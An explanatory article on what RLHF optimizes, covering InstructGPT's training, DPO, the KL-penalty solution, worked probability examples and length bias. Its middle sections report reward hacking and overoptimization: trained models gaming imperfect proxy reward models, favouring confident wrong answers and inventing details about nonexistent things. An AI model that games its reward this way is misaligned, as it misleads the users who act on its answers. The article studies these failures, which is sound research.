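# What RLHF optimizes for: interaction quality, capability, factual grounding and tool use

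## How a language model is turned into an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the better ones. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions, and later to make ChatGPT. Most chat assistants since then have been trained with RLHF or a method derived from it.

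People often claim that RLHF makes a model easier, safer and more predictable to use, but doesn't improve its reasoning or accuracy. They say a model needs a different kind of training to learn facts and use tools such as search engines. This claim is about what one stage of training contributes, so judging it requires some knowledge of the stages.

### What a base model does

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. This stage, called pretraining, uses a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and produces a base model. The base model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Its output is a continuation of whatever the user typed, even if that was an instruction.

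*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, compares how two models responded to a one-line request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), produced three more story requests instead of a story, including one about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. InstructGPT began the story, writing about a lost and exhausted frog looking for a time machine.

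GPT-3's output was consistent with its training. On a web page, a line that asks for a story may well be part of a list of writing exercises, in which case the most likely next line is another exercise. The output is therefore poor evidence about whether GPT-3 could write the story. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate their point but did not pick among the outputs, and they add that GPT-3 can do such tasks if the user words the prompt more carefully. When they asked it what a list was for in a short piece of code, it replied with four multiple-choice options, though it answered the question in about half of the tries.

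Users of base models learned to phrase their requests so that an answer was the natural continuation. In few-shot prompting, for example, they put a few worked examples before the question. Two InstructGPT researchers held a contest in which each had an hour to find the opening text that worked best on GPT-3. An assistant is meant to make this effort unnecessary.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

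OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It selected them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. The prompts came from both these contractors and customers who had tried early versions of InstructGPT.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote demonstrations, which are answers that show the desired behaviour, for about 13,000 prompts. They also wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. SFT trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on a much smaller and more carefully prepared body of text. The model learns to imitate the demonstrations, so an answer becomes the likely continuation of a request. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026),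 a guide for researchers, SFT teaches a model how to respond but not which responses are better than others.

That second kind of information came from contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were about ten times as many comparisons as prompts. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for the answer that contractors would be likely to prefer. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters throughout, much smaller than the model it scored, because it saved computing and training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

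The reward model was also noisy, because the contractors whose rankings it was trained on agreed with each other about the better answer about 73% of the time. It correctly predicted just under 70% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in its training data.

The last step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, all from customers and none with human labels. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the model from being optimized too far toward the score, a KL penalty reduced the reward when its output probabilities moved away from those of the SFT model. The final version also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text to limit the damage to other skills. No person reviewed the answers during this step and nothing checked them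 against facts, so the contractors' knowledge of what was true could influence this training only through the reward model's scores.

### Later methods and the pipelines of 2026

Three changes followed. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as training on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. With AI-generated preferences, a language model replaces most of the human raters who compare answers; *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) traces this approach to Constitutional AI and RLAIF. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a final number with the correct one.

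Current pipelines combine these methods in no fixed order. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and its developers released the model after every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Apertus 1.5, one of several models that *Represented but misread* (2026) follows stage by stage, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train separate experts for fields such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, combining experts by merging their parameters, and returning to SFT to close the gaps found. Some models skip reinforcement learning. In a common pattern described in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a small model only imitates the written reasoning of a larger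 one.

RLHF in the old sense has become a small part of some of these pipelines. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained a model in eight stages. RLHF came last, after training for mathematics, coding, instruction following and several kinds of tool use, because a learned reward is easy to game and a late stage leaves less time for gaming it. The RLHF stage used no new human judgments. A publicly available reward model scored the answers to about 76,000 prompts, so human preferences entered only through that model. The SFT stage used nine million examples, compared with InstructGPT's 13,000, and Chang and colleagues describe it as building capability rather than as a warm-up.

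### The argument that RLHF improves only interaction

A recent statement of the common claim comes from Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models. In Verma's scheme pretraining gives a model knowledge, SFT gives it form, preference training gives it taste, and reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes gives it judgment. Preference training shapes "taste well and correctness poorly", because its judge is a person or a model of one, and Verma notes that such models "can be flattered and fooled". Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises:

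1. Preference training rewards the answers that raters prefer.
2. Raters judge ease, tone and apparent quality better than they judge correctness.
3. Training shifts probability among answers that the model can already give.

Therefore interaction improves while reasoning and knowledge do not, and these need other signals.

Saying that the training rewards what raters prefer is close to describing the method, but it doesn't specify where the preferences come from. Verma points out that the preference pairs for DPO can record a safety filter's decisions or the outcomes of a product in use. A developer could also mark the correct answer as the preferred one. The premise that training rewards preferences supports the conclusion only when those preferences are matters of taste.

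When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it wrote that the model sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and the first reason it listed was that "during RL training, there's currently no source of truth". The InstructGPT contractors were told to consider truthfulness, but when their criteria conflicted, they put helpfulness to the user first in labeling the training data. They prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. They were also generally supposed to skip items beyond their expertise, so the reward model was probably trained on few expert judgments of hard questions.

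People who claim that training only redistributes probability usually cite OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT. It describes the training as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues' paper supports the claim about compute. Training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the largest SFT model and 60 for the largest InstructGPT model, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second). With so little compute, the model is unlikely to have learned much that was new, but the figures don't rule out that it learned something. They also provide little evidence about later pipelines that use far more compute after pretraining.

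Even if all three premises are true, they don't fully support the conclusion. Raters who judge correctness badly may still do better than chance, in which case the reward favours true answers to some degree. Training can also improve a model by making it more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. GPT-3 answered the question about the code on roughly half its tries. If training made it answer every time, the user would have a better model for that question. Whether this counts as an improvement in capability or only in reliability depends on how many tries the test allows.

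Verma calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", meaning that it can only strengthen attempts the model already makes, even when the rewards are checkable. If that limit rules out better reasoning from preference training, it also rules out better reasoning from checkable rewards. The limit therefore can't justify looking to "other signals" such as checkable rewards for better reasoning, and the case for treating the two differently has to rest on how well raters judge correctness. Ettinger and colleagues dispute the limit for preference training itself. They report that DPO on carefully built pairs of contrasting answers extended Olmo 3's reasoning beyond what SFT alone had achieved.

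### What a comparison has to hold fixed

The frog story compares a base model with a finished one, which has also gone through SFT and reinforcement learning with a reward model. The example doesn't show which of these stages made the difference. SFT alone might have been enough, since it trains the model to imitate answers to requests. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, ratings rose in steps from plain GPT-3 to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prefix, then to the SFT model, and then to the models trained with reinforcement learning. The total gain therefore can't all be credited to learning from preferences, because it includes the effects of a good prompt and 13,000 demonstrations.

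Only a comparison with the SFT model isolates the effect of the preference stage, so the informative win rates in the InstructGPT paper are those against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The final InstructGPT model also had extra pretraining text mixed into its training, so the cleanest comparison uses the variant trained without it. In longer pipelines, the equivalent baseline is the model immediately before the preference stage, which may be several stages past SFT.

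Rufus-Air's RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems and on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, changed by at most 1.3 points. The large gain on IFBench, from 63.8 to 77.8, had come four stages earlier, in training aimed at instruction following. A reader who compared only the base model with the finished one could easily attribute that gain to RLHF. The flat mathematics scores fit the common claim, but they come from one run whose prompts the developers had selected. With other sets of prompts, Chang and colleagues saw coding, instruction following or scientific reasoning get worse.

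The stages have also begun to overlap. Olmo 3's base model was trained on instructions and written-out reasoning late in pretraining, so it no longer purely predicts web text. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct include answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, all of which OpenAI had put through preference training. A model that imitates these answers picks up some effects of that training before its own preference stage begins. Comparing the final model with its SFT version therefore understates what preferences contributed overall.

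Scores for base models are also uncertain because they depend on the prompt. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares models after each training stage, and it shows the base models three worked examples first because they tend to be unstable without them. The models also copy the examples' formatting, such as lists and emphasis, so the study runs each base model twice, with and without that formatting in the examples.

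## What the preference objective rewards

The premise that preference training rewards the answers raters prefer can be stated exactly in mathematical terms, using a model of how people compare answers and a rule for changing the language model's probabilities in response. The rule is simple enough to work through by hand on a small example, first with a reward that measures preference and then with one that measures truth.

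### From comparisons to a reward

A rater who compares two answers reports only which one is better. RLHF needs a number for each answer, and the usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

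P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A.

Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the raters' recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a pair in which w won and l lost, the loss to be minimized is

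loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points above the winner. For each ranking by a contractor, Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs and processed them together, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset.

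The loss contains no term for truth. It depends only on the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant, say 10 points, to all of those rewards leaves it unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that such a shift doesn't change the best trained model either. The reward therefore has no built-in threshold between acceptable and unacceptable answers. If every answer to a question is wrong, raters still pick a winner, and the reward model learns to score one wrong answer above the rest.

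### The KL penalty and the solution

Reinforcement learning then changes the language model. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model, normally the SFT model, gives answer y to some prompt, and p(y) for the probability after training. The training looks for the p that maximizes

average reward under p − β × KL(p, p₀)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models give each answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model more often gives answers that the old one rarely gave. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

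Without the KL penalty, a model maximizes its reward by giving the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent it. People rarely want a model that can give only one answer, even if that answer is the best.

With the penalty, the best solution is

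p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's new probability is its old one times exp(reward/β), and Z is the sum of these products over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out. Taking logarithms of the solution gives r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting that in place of the reward in the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

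β log Z − β × KL(p, p\*)

The first term does not depend on p. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the only best solution.

Training changes the odds of answer A over answer B by a factor of exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), which follows from dividing the solution for A by the solution for B. If the two answers earn the same reward, training does not change the odds between them.

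### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model answers a factual question correctly but tersely 30% of the time, wrongly but confidently 20% of the time, and correctly and in detail 10% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it admits that it doesn't know. Raters like detail and confidence and dislike being told nothing, so suppose the four answers earn rewards of 0, 1, 1.5 and −1, in that order. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rewards mean that raters would choose the wrong, confident answer over the correct, terse one 73% of the time, and the correct, detailed answer over the wrong one 62% of the time.

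With β = 1, multiplying the four probabilities by 1, 2.72, 4.48 and 0.37 gives 0.300, 0.544, 0.448 and 0.147. Dividing these products by their sum, 1.439, gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the result for a truth reward, which gives 1 to a correct answer, −1 to a wrong one and 0 to an admission of ignorance.

| Answer | Old probability | Rater reward | New probability | Truth reward | New probability |
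|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and terse | 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.20 | 1 | 0.38 | −1 | 0.05 |
| Correct and detailed | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Admits not knowing | 0.40 | −1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.26 |

Under the rater reward, correct answers rise from 40% to 52%, but wrong answers also rise, from 20% to 38%. Accuracy among attempts, the share of the model's attempted answers that are correct, falls from 67% to 58%. The model will therefore score higher on a quiz that ignores wrong answers, but it will mislead people who act on its answers more often.

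Under the truth reward, correct answers rise to 70%, wrong ones fall to 5%, and accuracy among attempts reaches 94%. The starting model, β and the formula are unchanged, so the loss of accuracy in the first case comes from the reward, and the same algorithm can serve either aim. Raters who looked up the facts could supply much the same reward as a checking program.

The example also shows how the divergence penalty works. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of −0.05 and no penalty. Always giving the correct, detailed answer raises the reward to 1.5, but the penalty is 2.30, so the total is −0.80. The reweighted model has an average reward of 0.74 and a penalty of 0.38, for a total of 0.36, which is the highest possible.

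A lower β reduces the penalty for large moves. At β = 0.5, the rater reward produces correct answers 60% of the time and wrong ones 38%, and admissions of ignorance nearly disappear. As β approaches zero, the probability of the correct, detailed answer approaches 100%. This result depends on that answer scoring half a point more than the wrong, confident one. If raters had scored the wrong answer at 1.6, the same process would have made the model always wrong.

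### Answers with zero or very small probability

If the starting model gives an answer a probability of zero, its probability after RLHF is also zero, whatever the reward. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a probability above zero, and therefore concludes that RLHF can't create that capacity.

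The argument is valid, but the definition of "capacity" makes it less informative than it sounds. A language model's output layer gives every token some positive probability, so nearly every model has the "capacity" to answer nearly every question. The practical obstacle is that some of these probabilities are very small. To raise an answer from one in a billion to roughly even odds against everything else, exp(r/β) has to reach a billion. With β = 1, that requires a reward lead of 20.7 points, which corresponds to raters preferring the answer in all but one of a billion comparisons. With β = 0.1, it requires a lead of only 2.07, or 89% of comparisons. Even then, reinforcement learning has to sample the answer at least once before it can reward it.

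### The solution as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. In the four-answer example, the evidence favours the wrong, confident answer by 2.72 to 1 and counts against admitting ignorance by the same ratio.

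Training on a reward learned from raters moves the model towards what it would have said given that raters like the answer, which may differ from what it would have said given that the answer is true. This Bayesian reading also explains why so much of the starting model survives training. Its vocabulary, grammar and factual associations are all in the prior, and the reward changes the odds only between answers it scores differently.

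Korbak and colleagues use this reading to separate two ways training can fail. Developers may have specified the wrong target distribution, or the training may approximate the right one badly. The four-answer calculation reaches its target exactly, so all the extra wrong answers come from the target, and a better optimizer wouldn't have prevented them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a similar account but describes training as approaching the Bayesian update as it converges, so the approximation can still be poor.

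### How DPO follows

Computing the solution directly is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this by reading the formula backwards. If a reward determines a best model, then a model also determines the reward for which it would be best:

r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

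loss = −log σ(β log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β log(p(l)/p₀(l)))

This expression can be computed from only the two language models and a pair of answers. Training lowers the loss by increasing the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with the starting model, and it makes larger adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF on summarization and single-turn dialogue in experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

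In the four-answer example, training on the rater reward multiplied the probability of the correct, detailed answer by 3.11 and that of the wrong, confident one by 1.89. The logarithm of the ratio between those factors is 0.5, which matches the algebra because the two rewards also differ by 0.5. So DPO has no separate reward model, but it still optimises a reward, which is implicit in the trained model's probabilities. If the preference pairs favour confident errors, DPO trains the model towards those errors, as RLHF would.

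### Optimizing against an imperfect reward model

The discussion so far assumes that the reward matches raters' preferences exactly. In practice, the reward comes from a model that only estimates those preferences, and training makes the answers it scores highest more likely, including those it scores too highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. Two are common, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third is worse than either and has a starting probability of only 2%, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward. The reward model looks informative on a typical sample, but strong optimization concentrates probability on the third answer.

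The effect can be abrupt. Suppose the model in the four-answer example also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a nonsense answer that the reward model mistakenly gives 5 points. The nonsense would make up about 9% of the trained model's answers at β = 1 and 85% at β = 0.5.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this happens with language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using PPO and best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.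 In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With d for the square root of the divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

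best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it bends down, so under best-of-n the score peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies gave a smaller b. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

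Noise in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. If a proxy's errors are random and, like true quality, normally distributed, true quality should still rise, though by less than the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

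One example from Gao and colleagues is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge". With a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. Gao and colleagues warn that single questions are noisy, but this one illustrates that a high gold score doesn't make an answer correct. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model it learned from, and leaves out any errors that human raters make.

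### What later work found

Overoptimization can happen without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. When the penalty on that movement was loose, the models often peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. The smallest model got worse soonest, and the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

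Part of the explanation is that a finite set of comparisons doesn't determine a unique DPO solution. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, in which one rater prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. The loss is at its minimum whether the model splits its probability equally between those two or always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that overoptimization persists across RLHF, DPO and selection among samples.

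The KL penalty limits the damage less reliably than its role in the formula suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like stopping training early and gave no better gold score for a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward mathematically as true quality plus an error. If the errors are independent of quality and very large ones are sufficiently rare, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit. If large errors are more common than that (the error distribution is "heavy-tailed"), a model can earn an enormous reward by producing outputs with extreme errors a tiny fraction of the time, while hardly diverging from the starting model and being no better than it. The two open reward models the paper examined looked mostly safe in this respect.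 However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

More preference data postpones the peak, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimized by best-of-n and by applying the exp(reward/β) formula directly to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. The highest gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that quantity by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but linear and square-root growth fitted far worse. Their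 theory implies that the distance a model can safely move from its starting point should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also lists ways researchers have tried to improve the reward models: combining several of them, collecting new preferences as the model changes, and training them to be more robust. Gao and colleagues' curve suggests why new preferences would help. If a developer covers the same distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score rises by b × d × log k, assuming the constants stay the same from round to round.

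### Two reward models that taught opposite habits

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that closely resembles the four-answer example. They trained two small proxy reward models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.2, on comparisons from the same pool, and matched them so that each predicted 79.8% of held-out preferences correctly. They used each proxy to train a Qwen and a Llama language model through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The gold standard was the average score of two larger reward models.

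Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off and didn't fall much, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the penalty. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts like early stopping, since a model that stops near the peak doesn't reach the decline.

The two proxies differed in what they overvalued. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and the Llama proxy to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on plain factual questions and on questions about studies, towns and companies that don't exist. The Qwen language model behaved as follows:

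| | Before RL | Trained with Qwen proxy | Trained with Llama proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 41% | 35% | 21% |
| Factual questions left unanswered | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| Invented details about nonexistent things | 83% | 97% | 17% |

Among the factual questions the model answered, accuracy works out at about 46% before reinforcement learning, 39% with the Qwen proxy and 64% with the Llama proxy. The Qwen proxy happened to favour guessing, while the Llama proxy happened to favour not answering, which also halved the number of correct answers. Neither rewarded correctness itself. Two reward models can therefore agree with the same preferences equally often and still train opposite habits, so a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to the behaviour it will produce.

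The results also fit the rule that answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. Both proxies scored answers about the same whether or not they adopted a user's mistaken suggestion, and reinforcement learning hardly changed how often the models adopted one. By contrast, the Qwen proxy overvalued formatting, which accounted for about a third of the Qwen model's unbacked gain by the end of training.

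### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible solution for each prompt separately, and real training only approximates it. PPO takes a limited number of steps, learns from the answers it samples, and may stop long before it converges. There may also be no setting of the model's parameters that produces the ideal distribution. The result also depends on the optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, though it eventually reached a higher gold score. The formula also leaves out the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into InstructGPT's training.

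A larger departure from the formula is that a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Rewarding an answer to one question has no effect on other questions in the formula, but in a real model, an update that makes one confident answer more likely can make confident answers to other questions more likely too. Wang and colleagues' training prompts rarely included questions without an answer, yet the models trained with the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of the tests, a general habit they had learned from ordinary prompts. A habit of checking calculations could presumably spread in the same way, so we can't tell from the formula alone how much training on preferences for some questions will help or harm a model's answers to others.

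## Ease of use, safety and predictability

Interaction quality is how easy, safe and predictable a model is to use, apart from what it knows or can work out. A model is easy to use if a plain request gets a usable answer. Researchers usually measure ease of use by asking people, or a language model, which of two answers they prefer. A safe model declines harmful requests, answers harmless ones and doesn't write abusive text. Researchers usually measure safety by how often the model refuses test prompts and how often it writes something toxic.

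Predictability can mean that a model answers equally well however the user words the request, which researchers test by rewording prompts. It can also mean that the model gives much the same answer every time, which they test by sampling many answers to one prompt.

### What a win rate measures

The best-known evidence on ease of use is InstructGPT's win rates, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred its answer to another model's. The contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (± 3 points), and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix 71% of the time (± 4 points). They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

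Under the Bradley-Terry model, InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of 1.73 points, and its 71% win rate against GPT-3 with a well-chosen prefix corresponds to a lead of 0.90. The prefix closed about half the gap without any training. That half of InstructGPT's lead is ease of use, since users don't have to do the prompting themselves. InstructGPT also won 73% of comparisons against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Most of that gain probably came from the preference stage, since mixing in pretraining text made little difference to the ratings.

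A win rate measures how often raters prefer an answer but not how strongly. It also depends on who is rating and what the prompts ask for. The InstructGPT contractors judged requests that other people had written, so they had to guess what those people wanted. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming and only about 18% for classification or question answering, so the result applies mainly to writing.

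Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model hadn't merely learned the habits of one group. The choice of prompts didn't explain the preference either, because the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which should have favoured the older model.

The contractors also rated individual answers. Compared with GPT-3, InstructGPT more often attempted the right task, followed explicit constraints such as a two-paragraph limit, and used language suitable for a customer assistant. These ratings show ease of use more clearly than an overall preference, which can also reflect length, tone or apparent expertise.

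### Length and formatting

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" Both come from 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, an open model family. The SFT model wrote about 290 words in four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, the model wrote about 500 words, with a numbered list of five points, bold labels, and separate lists of applications and challenges. The answer grew even though the developers had used a version of DPO designed to control length.

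Lambert describes the information in the two answers as similar, but the second explains that the method compares pairs of actions and infers a reward from them, which the first mentions only in passing. A reader might reasonably prefer the second answer for that explanation, for its layout, or because it looks more thorough, and a single vote doesn't show which reason applied.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of long answers to questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences about conversations (RLCD). They then grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band, where a gain couldn't come from a large change in length.

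| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The last row comes from an experiment in which a formula replaced the reward model. The formula scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length, and it did about as well as a reward learned from preferences. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers.

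The models learned more than how to write longer answers. For WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model. These answers were longer on average than those of the model trained on the length formula, but they won just 48% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training lowered the model's win rate on all three datasets. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

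The reward models seem to have relied heavily on answer length. On WebGPT, the ordinary reward model predicted 61.5% of preferences correctly. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers had no advantage, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. Much of the extra length was unnecessary. Rescaling the rewards during training cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred the shorter answers to those from ordinary PPO 49% of the time.

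### Style corrections and the value of style

Public leaderboards rank chat models by similar comparisons, so developers can raise a model's rank by making its answers longer. Lambert describes models that scored far better on automatic leaderboards without a matching gain on Arena, where members of the public vote. By 2024, one paper had reported that a 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge. Lambert thinks such results come from narrow tuning and don't carry over to general use.

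AlpacaEval and another test, WildBench, now apply linear length corrections. One way to make such a correction is to add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c × (length of A − length of B))

Fitting c to the votes estimates how strongly raters favour length, and removing the length term gives the win rate expected for answers of equal length. Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons, a lead of 0.85 points, and 0.6 points of that lead come from its longer answers. The remaining 0.25 points correspond to a win rate of 56%. The same method can adjust for headings, lists or bold text.

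A correction of this kind treats all length alike, so it removes a real advantage when an answer is longer because it covers something the other leaves out. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public chat arena, acknowledges that style biases the arena's votes and is difficult to separate from what users want. It adds that people may find a model more fluent or reliable because it responds faster, which no adjustment for formatting would correct.

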